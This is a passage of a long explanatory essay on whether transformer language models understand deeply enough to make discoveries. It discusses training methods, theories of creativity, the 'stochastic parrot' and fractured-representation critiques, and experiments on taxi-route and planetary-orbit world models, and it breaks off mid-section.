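# Do transformer language models understand enough to make discoveries beyond their training data?

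## What would count as deep knowledge, and what would count as a leap?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Nearly all the well-known ones are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 in which each position in a text can draw on the positions before it. The largest have processed far more writing than a person could read in a lifetime. Researchers disagree about whether these models understand that material, and whether they understand it well enough to find things nobody has written down. They disagree partly because they use "understand" and "discover" in different senses.

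### How a model learns

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring information from earlier positions into the current one. The layers between them process what has arrived and add associated facts. At the top of the stack the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. As Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, put it, the probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

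$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training raises this probability for texts in a vast collection, which may include most of the web. Suppose one text contains the sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist", and the model gives "physicist" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8, it would be about 0.2. An automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal settings, called weights, to reduce the penalty. This is still the standard way to begin training, according to *RLP* (2025), which proposes adding a reward to this stage.

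After this stage, a model only continues text and may well follow a question with more questions, so developers train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on this later training, describes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which mostly teaches it form. In preference tuning, a second model trained on human judgements scores the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an ordinary program checks the answers, for example by running unit tests on code or checking that the answer to a sum exactly matches the known one.

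The last method matters most here, because the reward depends on whether an answer is right and not on whether a person would have written it. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for such training, gives the quantity that the procedure maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

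Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is the model's attempt, and $r$ is 1 if the check accepts the attempt and 0 if it does not. The second term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. As the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the model makes perhaps 15 guesses at a problem, and training reinforces the correct ones. If all 15 are wrong, there is nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries would earn a reward in only about 14% of such batches, so the method needs a model that already guesses fairly well. According to the programmer Willison (2025), OpenAI's o1 started the trend in September 2024. Willison also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the method the "de facto new major stage"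 of training in 2025.

Neither kind of training prescribes what should happen inside the network, but the network forms representations, which are patterns of numbers that stand for a thing, a fact or a relation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. Researchers found a pattern in the model that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also when the input was a picture of the bridge. Its activity was strongest only for that bridge. This correlation didn't show that the model used the pattern, so the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing an internal activation in this way is a causal intervention,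 and it tests whether the model uses what it appears to encode.

### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known version of the puzzle raised by all this stored knowledge when he interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 8 August 2023). Patel said that models had memorised more or less the whole of human knowledge and yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He added that even a "moderately intelligent person" with so much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure.

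Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said the models showed ordinary creativity and knew enough to have an advantage, particularly in biology, but were not yet skilled enough to combine what they knew. In February 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* named the question after Patel and repeated his report that nobody had given a good answer. Writers have since offered several explanations, including Gwern's in *AI Daydreaming*, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made the question outdated in its original form. It is still useful because it connects a claim about what models know to a claim about what they can produce, and the two need separate definitions.

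### Deep and shallow knowledge

A model's knowledge is deeper the more it reuses one internal structure wherever a concept applies, rather than relying on separate surface patterns for different cases. The extreme case of shallow knowledge is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The idea of depth is older, and Beckmann and Queloz draw on a philosophical tradition that defines understanding as grasping how facts are connected rather than just accumulating them.

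The definition is useful because experimenters can check it. Imagine two models that both give the right city, colour and opening year for the Golden Gate Bridge, in English and in French. The first has a single representation of the bridge that it uses for every answer. The second has six unconnected mechanisms, one for each question in each language. An experimenter finds what is active in each model during the English question about the city and replaces it with the corresponding activity for the Brooklyn Bridge. All six of the first model's answers should change to those for the Brooklyn Bridge, while only the English answer about the city changes in the second.

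Real models fall between these two. Beckmann and Queloz argue that elaborate mechanisms and crude rules of thumb exist side by side in the same network, so it makes sense to ask which of them a model uses for a given task. A model can have deep knowledge of arithmetic but only shallow knowledge of chess openings. Next-word prediction is the goal of training and leaves open how the network meets it, so the common criticism that a model "only predicts the next word" doesn't help answer this question.

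A second kind of test looks only at behaviour, on cases where surface patterns should fail. Suppose a network is trained on pictures of red squares and blue circles, each with a caption that names the colour and the shape, and is then tested on a red circle. The test case is out-of-distribution, which means that it differs from the training examples in a specified way. Here, it combines a colour and a shape that both appeared in training, but never together. A network that represents colour and shape separately can produce the right caption, while one that has in effect stored two whole pictures can only give the caption of one or the other.

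Such a test is easy to get wrong. In the same example, every red thing in training was a square, so the pictures don't determine whether "red" means the colour or the shape. A fair test would add, say, green squares and blue triangles to the training pictures, so that a learner could separate colour from shape and only the tested combination would be new.

"Out-of-distribution" means little unless we know how the test cases differ from the training data. In an experiment on the board game Othello, which Beckmann and Queloz recount, researchers trained a small model on records of games but held back every game with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible play. The model still produced legal moves in those games. The researchers knew exactly what was new to the model because they controlled its training data. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model has already processed,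 and Kambhampati told Science News that in general nobody can tell from a fixed set of problems whether a system is reasoning or remembering. Small models with known training data are therefore important evidence in this debate.

### What makes a step a leap

A leap is a step to a useful new idea that existing work does not suggest by routine methods. Patent law has a similar standard: in most countries, an invention must be useful, new, and not obvious to someone ordinarily skilled in the field (Franceschelli and Musolesi). In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden mentions an AI program from about 1983 that met this standard with a patented design for a three-dimensional silicon chip. Few people would rank that design with the theory of relativity, which is a good reason to treat leaps as a matter of degree. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden recommends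 asking how creative an idea is, and in which way, rather than whether it is creative.

Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a sleeve is creative in the psychological sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. The psychological sense is hard to apply to a language model because the idea may have appeared in its training text. Patel's question is about historical novelty, which scholars can at least investigate by searching the literature for earlier versions of the idea.

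"In which way" is the subject of Boden's best-known scheme, which distinguishes three kinds of creativity.

The first is *combining* familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump or the picture of the atom as a small solar system. There must be an intelligible link between the two ideas that people find valuable.

*Exploring* means finding something new within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, without changing its rules. A street artist who draws a new portrait explores a style, and so does a chemist who works out a molecule that existing theory allows but nobody has described.

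*Transforming* changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, chemists used to think organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string in benzene closes into a ring, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is vague, because any rule change, however trivial, allows something that the old rules did not. Someone has to judge whether the change is superficial. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) sorts methods for getting ideas out of models by the kind of creativity each is likely to produce.

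The person in Patel's question, who links two causes of one symptom and sees a cure, is combining ideas. Boden thought this the easiest kind of creativity for people and the hardest for computers. In 2009, programs could produce endless combinations, but they lacked the rich store of world knowledge that lets a person tell an apt combination from a pointless one. By 2023, language models had acquired something like that store, or at least its contents, which makes Patel's question more puzzling than it may first appear.

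Usefulness is harder to define than novelty. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, points out that combining a few known facts into a correct new one is not especially difficult. It is harder to produce a result that matters, which scientists judge partly by taste and fashion. The commentary also separates computed results, such as the protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, from conceptual ideas, such as natural selection, which other people can grasp and build on. The distinction is useful, but the two categories can overlap. Harvey's idea that the heart is a pump was conceptual, but he also argued for it by calculating how much blood the heart moves.

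### Which human?

People often ask whether models are creative "at a human level", and the answer depends heavily on which human they have in mind.

Most adults never make a discovery that is new in history, though they make jokes, comparisons and small practical inventions every day. Amodei claimed in 2023 that models already drew connections "of the kind that an ordinary person would draw", and if an ordinary adult is the standard, there is little left to dispute. Patel's comparison sounds similar, but the "moderately intelligent person" in his question has memorised nearly everything ever written. No such person exists, so nobody can check what that person would notice. Real people with the relevant facts have often missed the connection between them. Breeders, for example, practised selection for centuries before Darwin and Wallace proposed that a similar process occurs in nature.

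A working researcher is a more demanding and more practical standard, since there are plenty of researchers to compare with. Most of their work is exploration. Boden says that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare transformations had opened. Models have passed this standard in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites hundreds of important results that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to reach, including a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The comparison is much less settled in fields where no program can check the answer.

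A higher standard is to produce a new framework, as Einstein, Darwin and Kekulé did, and AI has done little so far to meet it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees hardly any sign yet that AI systems can pose important questions of their own or open up deep new areas of mathematics. Almost every human scientist would fail this test too. The computer scientist Seymour Papert warned of the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of calling AI a failure because it does not match the heights of human intelligence, and Boden applies his warning to creativity. A critic who starts by comparing models with ordinary people and switches to Einstein once they pass has changed the question. The high standard is still legitimate for someone who wants to know whether AI could replace the whole of science, because that includes its rare transformations.

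Models have also improved too unevenly for a single level of ability to mean much. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the range of human ability had turned out to be wide and that models enter it at different times for different tasks. He said models were perhaps already superhuman at writing without the letter E, but made "really dumb mistakes" when proving fairly simple theorems. Three years later, mathematical proof is among their greatest strengths.

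### Representation and results

Experimenters use interventions and carefully built test cases to study how a model represents what it knows internally. What new results the model can reach is a separate question about its output, which experts answer by checking whether a result is correct, new and worth having. Franceschelli and Musolesi make a related distinction between judging a creative product and judging the process behind it, and they reach different conclusions about each.

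Deep knowledge does not guarantee discoveries. Many physics teachers understand mechanics thoroughly and never add to it. A discoverer also needs a question worth asking, the persistence to try many ideas, and some way to tell the good ones from the bad. A model could have a well-ordered internal structure for a whole subject and still produce nothing new because nobody set it to search for new ideas, or because it stopped too early.

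Discoveries do not prove deep knowledge either. Boden describes evolutionary programs that make random changes to their own rules to produce images. A person then picks the best images to breed the next generation. Some of the images astonish viewers, though the program has no grasp of what makes an image good. A language model could likewise owe part of its success to making thousands of attempts and having a checker throw out the failures. Kambhampati similarly argues that because training rewards every token on the way to a correct answer, including dead ends, a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were the ones that mattered.

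Whether a leap is evidence of deep knowledge depends partly on how many attempts it took. Blind search becomes hopeless as the number of possible ideas grows, because almost all of them are worthless and even a fast checker can test only a small fraction. A system that reaches a distant result in a few dozen attempts must therefore have something inside it that guides the search, while one that needed a billion attempts may not. Anyone who cites a discovery as evidence of understanding should report how many attempts it took and what checked the results.

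## Why do some researchers think that models' knowledge is shallow?

### The stochastic parrot

The criticism that language models only handle surface patterns became famous in March 2021, well before ChatGPT, when the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, since the model draws each word from a list of probabilities. Much of the paper is about other dangers, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in web text. They made the point about meaning as a warning, because readers who see fluent text assume that somebody meant something by it.

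In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning if it learns only from the form of language, with no access to what words refer to. The phrase "stochastic parrot" drew on this argument, but in popular use it came to stand for the cruder claim that models repeat or reshuffle their training text.

The cruder claim, that models simply copy their training text, is easier to test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on made-up rules like those of an invented language. One set of rules requires a very odd choice of words throughout a story of about 20 sentences. Another requires extra verbs that have nothing to do with the sentence, so the model has to produce words that would normally be implausible there. The translation tasks require it to combine invented rules about vocabulary, word forms, meaning and word order. Ordinary text contains very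 little like this, and the paper presents the results as evidence that models form abstractions by way of meaning. Following such rules is evidence against simple copying, but a model could do it with either one well-organised body of knowledge or a great many separate skills. More recent critics have concentrated on that difference.

### A bag of map pieces

In *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) tried to describe what he felt was missing from the models of November 2025. He imagines someone photographing many small parts of a world map, putting the photographs in a bag and forgetting the map. He thinks an intelligent person would assemble the pieces into one map again. In his sceptical moods, he thinks a model just has the bag, and can chain together three or four pieces to answer a question but fails when the answer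 is spread over too many.

He argues that such a mind would never hypothesise continental drift, because noticing that South America would fit against Africa requires looking at both coasts together. Photographs of Brazil and Nigeria contain the evidence, but nobody will see the fit while they lie in different parts of the bag. The model also wouldn't notice if the pieces contradicted each other so badly that no single map could contain them all.

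Wentworth had seen models do something like this in mathematical proofs. A model would define a symbol to mean one thing and later make an assumption that fitted only a different meaning. It might let $n$ stand for the number of guests at a party and a page later treat $n$ as any even number. He compares the result to a crystal whose regions are each regular but do not line up where they meet. His ideal is to start a proof from an intuitive picture of why the theorem is true and then translate it into mathematics. Someone who works from a single picture should be consistent without much effort, so he takes the inconsistencies as strong evidence that the model had no such picture.

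Models have become much better at proofs since Wentworth wrote this. He had already conceded that larger models assemble larger consistent chunks. But he thought that people notice and repair contradictions as they go, without needing a bigger brain, though he said he was not very confident of this.

Many of the replies questioned his view of people. One reader had assumed while playing a strategy game that equal fixed bonuses to food and industry were about equally good, and that equal percentage bonuses were too. At typical levels both could not be true, because 10% more industry might be worth 5 units and 10% more food only half a unit. The reader played for dozens of hours before noticing. Another pointed out that millions of people must have looked at fairly accurate maps of the globe without thinking of continental drift. Someone else answered that they had thought of it as a child,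 before hearing of the theory. Evidently a child can come up with the idea, but most people don't, so a model that fails to produce it does no worse than most people on this test.

Other people who replied blamed the conditions in which models work. If two people held the same debate a hundred times and one of them forgot it each time, that person would come to look shallow. One reader suggested keeping a running list of every symbol's definition, adding it to each request, and having the model check its proof against the list. If this worked, the proof would be consistent even though the model's internal knowledge was still fragmented. That is a problem for Wentworth's conclusion about continental drift, because he infers what a model will never find from how it stores its knowledge, and a model that can take notes might put the pieces together in writing.

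One reader also proposed shuffling together the sentences of two proofs that share variable names and asking a model to sort them into two coherent proofs. This test would be more informative than waiting for a model to make a discovery like continental drift, because it has a known answer and directly measures whether the model can assemble pieces into a whole. Wentworth says his own evidence is his experience of using models. Finding out whether a network really holds disconnected pieces of knowledge requires examining its internals.

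### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Representational optimism is their term for the hope that good internal organisation develops on its own as developers add data and computing power. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation* instead. A representation is fractured when the network splits one concept into disconnected, redundant pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled when concepts that should be independent interfere with each other, as when an image generator cannot change the colour of someone's hair without also changing the leaves in the background. The opposite ideal is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network represents each concept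 once and keeps it separate from the others. The difference is like that between a program that reuses one function and a program that contains many slightly different copies of it.

Each network in the experiment draws a single picture. For any point, it takes the horizontal position $x$, the vertical position $y$ and the distance $d$ from the centre, along with a constant. It returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness:

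$$(h,s,v)=f(x,y,d)$$

Running this calculation for every point produces the whole image. The neurons between input and output apply simple functions, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. For example, a neuron might compute $g(x)=2e^{-x^2}-1$, where $x$ runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Its value is about 0.56 at both $x=0.5$ and $x=-0.5$, because squaring removes the sign. If later neurons receive the horizontal position only through $g$, the right half of the image will mirror the left, so the network encodes the symmetry once and uses it for both halves.

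These networks are also easy to inspect. Their only inputs are positions on a flat surface, so researchers can record one neuron's activity at every position and print the results as an image too. A language model has far too many possible inputs for researchers to do the same.

The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 images at a time, and a visitor chose one or more as parents. A program then made the next generation by crossing and mutating the neural networks that generated those images. The first networks were very small, and the program occasionally added a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and many changed direction when something interesting turned up, as when an egg might mutate into a teapot. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared somewhere between steps 20 and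 36, and a face-like pattern came before anything that resembled a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, to draw the same skull. Gradient descent got stuck on the evolved network's irregular wiring, so they first rebuilt that network as a regular stack of layers that performs exactly the same calculation. They replaced its weights with random numbers and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colours at every point of a 256-by-256 grid. The layered design could hold a well-organised solution, because the evolved network was one. The trained network drew a skull that looks the same as the original.

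The two networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetry emerges in the early layers and persists, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The neurons of the trained network are mostly irregular patchworks of fine detail with little relation to a skull, and symmetry appears only in the final output, after 12 layers.

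The researchers also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight made the mouth taller or shorter and another closed one eye, and the result was still a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. A single weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained network the stem tended to change along with the apple's size. The paper prints selected examples, but the complete set is public.

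Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network's organisation was spread across groups of neurons, where examining single neurons would miss it. When they recomputed each layer's main directions of variation, they found only slightly more order. They also changed the weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on how one divides up the neurons. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, while the trained one still fell apart. Networks built with the standard ReLU function were disordered too, so the unusual sine and bell-curve functions were not the cause.

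### What fracture would cost

Kumar and colleagues predict that even if a network draws the picture perfectly, fracture will do harm once a model has to go beyond what it has learned. They think it could impair generalisation, creativity and continual learning.

They argue that where examples are sparse, a model has to generalise by applying principles it learned where examples were more plentiful. If it has learned a principle only as a set of local versions, each tied to its own context, it may lack the version it needs. They expect this problem to be worst at the "borderlands of human knowledge", where people have written little and a discovery would be most valuable. They think more data would not solve it, because a frontier by definition has little data.

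These researchers argue that creativity suffers because inventing something new requires knowing which regularities to keep. The iPhone, for example, kept many features of phones and computers. Similarly, an artist who imagines a butterfly with one undersized wing should still give that wing the larger wing's pattern, shrunk to fit, but a network that has stored the two wings separately has no shared pattern to shrink.

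Redundancy harms continual learning. Suppose a model has one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. If it learns a better method of arithmetic in calculus, its arithmetic in physics will not improve.

The skull experiment supports some of these predictions better than others. It could not test generalisation, because the training data included every point of the picture and left none to predict. It bears only indirectly on creativity, because the researchers changed the network's weights, whereas a language model in use normally keeps its weights fixed and produces new text in response to new input. A network might combine its concepts well when given new input and still produce poor output when someone changes its weights. The experiment is most relevant to continual learning, because further training does change the weights. Even there, gradient descent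 adjusts many weights together in a direction that reduces error, which is very different from turning one weight up or down.

The argument about borderlands also depends on models getting little training in areas that people have written little about. This is less true than it was when models learned almost entirely from human text. In subjects where a program can check the answers, developers can give a model a lot of practice on problems that nobody has written about. The argument remains stronger for subjects where programs can't check the answers.

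### Is gradient descent to blame?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry early and built the skull on top of it, whereas gradient descent trained a network to reproduce the finished skull from the start. Language models are similarly trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Because calculus requires some arithmetic, a model may develop a makeshift version of arithmetic just for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's own evolutionary method but gave it finished pictures as explicit targets. The resulting networks were far more bloated than the originals, which suggests that the problem is aiming directly at a fixed goal, whichever method is used.

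Human taste and the site's design also contributed. Visitors kept the pictures they liked, and people tend to like symmetry. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which rebuilds Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors, reports that the initial networks had connections from brightness to hue and saturation, so the colours in early pictures tended to follow the shapes. So some of the tidiness that Kumar and colleagues admire was there from the start. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the trained skull network had the same inputs and functions available and remained disordered.

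Wiring makes a large difference. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the special wiring pattern of a Picbreeder network, randomised the other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its neurons became symmetrical. They then tried a method that starts with an ordinary dense network and repeatedly removes neurons that nearly duplicate others. In one case it cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer patterns. To score such networks, they nudged each weight and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while theirs always scored above zero. The score is crude, since a weight that did nothing would pass. But the experiments show that gradient descent can produce partial order in a suitable network, and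 that the suitable number of layers differs from picture to picture.

A direct attempt at a remedy followed in November 2026, from a team that includes two authors of the skull paper. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network alongside the main one. It tries to squeeze the main network's internal activity through a narrow bottleneck and then rebuild it, which is easier when the activity is regular. The main network has to minimise

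$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is its ordinary error and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the error in rebuilding its activity. The factor $\lambda(t)$ starts at zero and rises, so that the main network can first begin to learn its task. The second network learns only from the activity that it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it would adapt to the disorder, and the pressure on the main network would disappear.

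With this addition, gradient descent drew the butterfly with far more symmetrical neurons, although not in every run, and with a slight loss of detail in the butterfly's body. The researchers then tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. Here 3 divided by 2 is 50, because twice 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 such problems. Without the method, it fitted its training problems within about 1,000 steps, failed on the unseen half for tens of thousands more, and then quite suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Grokking took a median of 98,000 steps with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, and 8,000 when the researchers added the best version of their method. Without weight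 decay, the medians were 1,255,000 and 11,000, though two of the eight runs with the method never grokked.

These results support the idea that regular representations help a network to generalise. They also show that gradient descent can find a general solution without the new method, since the ordinary transformer eventually got at least 99% of the unseen problems right in all eight runs, with or without weight decay. Part of the speed-up may come simply from limiting the ways in which the transformer's activity could vary, because in some versions even a second network with frozen random weights made grokking two to three times faster. Modular division is also a closed problem with one rule, which makes it very different from the contents of the web.

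### From one image to a language model

The argument is weakest where it extends the skull result to language models. A network that draws one picture has plenty of room to store the two halves separately, but a language model has to fit an enormous variety of text into a limited number of weights, so storing the same thing twice leaves less room for everything else. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in a text, a kind of reuse that the skull network lacks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a different architecture might help. They also ask, but don't test, whether a network that had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, would at some point learn that all skulls are symmetrical or just accumulate more fragments.

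Their evidence about large models is mainly pairs of requests that call for the same skill, where the model gets one right and the other wrong. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence of fracture, which is too strong. A model with a single mechanism for addition would also get the second sum wrong if it misread one of the numbers, and one example of each kind is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

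In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed at the same task with the words of a sentence. After replacing "I" with "you", it also changed "am" to "are", which it should have left alone. The researchers see this as a sign that grammar is entangled with the ability to follow instructions. The two tasks are also unequal, because a list of numbers has no grammar to interfere with the replacements.

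Their best example comes from GPT-4o's image generator. It succeeded every time when asked for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but when asked for an ape instead, it always drew too many thumbs or too few fingers. Only one word of the request had changed, and the model could clearly draw an extra thumb. But it may have been worse at drawing apes' hands, which are rarer in pictures than human hands.

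GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have unified its arithmetic, or may just have had enough examples to cover the gap, as the trained skull network covers every point of its picture. They are right that better answers cannot show which happened, but this also makes their hypothesis hard to test by asking questions. If a failure counts as evidence of fracture but its disappearance does not count against it, researchers can only settle the matter by examining the model's internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point theoretically, arguing that two representations can be equivalent on all ordinary data and still differ once an experimenter intervenes. Kumar and colleagues do cite other researchers' studies of model internals, which found collections of local rules in models that play Othello or do arithmetic.

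A revised version of their paper, which appeared in October 2026, credits Büdenbender, whose 2021 thesis had already introduced the method of converting evolved networks into layers. The revision does not strengthen this part of the case, because the newest language model they tested themselves is still GPT-4o. The follow-up experiments on pictures do not strengthen it either. Do and colleagues left transformers out on purpose, because nobody yet knows what a well-organised solution would look like in one.

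A few studies have looked for separate representations in language models. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, researchers at Anthropic found that their model Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. This is an almost perfect example of fracture. Anthropic's Josh Batson thinks it is a mistake to expect the model to be coherent in this way, and compares it to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that models differ from people in using several different mechanisms in parallel, and do not think that this rules out understanding. Separate mechanisms need not be a defect if each works, but they become one when the model has to combine them, which was Wentworth's worry about the map.

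A model can also encounter the same concept in different forms, such as two human languages or two programming languages. Early in multilingual training, small models keep what they learn in each language almost entirely separate. *Reasoning Compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines a similar division in reasoning, using pairs of logically identical problems, one in an abstract formal language and the other in ordinary words. Models did consistently worse on the version in words. The two versions activated largely separate internal representations, and what a model learned from one carried over only weakly to the other.

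The weak carry-over is the most important of these findings because Kumar and colleagues predicted this problem for calculus and physics, and here it appears in a language model. It is a matter of degree, since "largely separate" allows some shared structure. If the largest models have the same division, practice on formal problems, which a program can check, would improve their reasoning in ordinary language less than their mathematics scores suggest.

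## Do models learn the underlying rule or the surface pattern?

Researchers can rarely work out everything that happens inside a large model, so many of them judge the depth of its knowledge from its answers. They change a familiar task slightly and check whether the model can still do it.

### A map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer that gives good directions has learned the map. They used the start and end points of real Manhattan taxi rides to write each ride as a string of tokens: the starting intersection, the destination, then directions such as "north, east, north". The transformers never received a map, but they could still have formed a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors how the things described are related, in this case the layout of the streets.

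The researchers prepared three sets of training routes: the shortest route for each trip, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks through the city. On trips that did not occur in training, each transformer produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the model trained on the first set found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Their next turn was also legal nearly 100% of the time, which earlier researchers had used as a sign of a good world model. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this sign is with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

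They therefore designed two stricter tests. In the *compression* test, one taxi reaches a corner from the south and another reaches it from the west, and both have the same destination. The same turns are now legal for both, so a model with a map should accept the same continuations. In the *distinction* test, the taxis are in different situations, so some sequence of turns must be legal for one and impossible for the other. The score is the share of such sequences that the model recognizes as legal for only one taxi. A model with a true map would score 1 on both tests.

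The researchers also added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to find its way from the new position.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
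| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

In the 1% column, each turn had a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only around a third of trips would have had any detour. Success fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was enough to make nearly every affected trip fail.

To show what the models had learned, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes. They started with the real intersections and used real streets wherever they could, adding a false one only when a route could not be drawn without it. Some streets on the resulting map are labelled northwest but run east, and others would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. The researchers also took correct routes and inserted random errors at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to Manhattan,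 so the model was not just making occasional errors while using an accurate map.

The map printed in the paper came from the random-walk model, which handled detours best, so a model can navigate quite robustly even when its map is incoherent. The difference between the models probably comes from their data, because data containing only shortest routes doesn't show what happens when a driver takes another street. The result was similar for Othello. A transformer trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers replaced some of its moves, while one trained on randomly generated games still played almost perfectly legal games.

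Like Beckmann and Queloz, the philosopher Ben Levinstein, interviewed in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* (Communications of the ACM), thinks that language models combine partial world models with shallower rules of thumb. The random-walk model fits this description. It distinguished different situations almost perfectly, but about half the time it treated two routes to the same situation as if they led to different ones.

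### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to things other than orbits:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law of gravitation, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, gives the force $F$ between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, where $G$ is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would learn this law by learning to predict planets' positions. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect.

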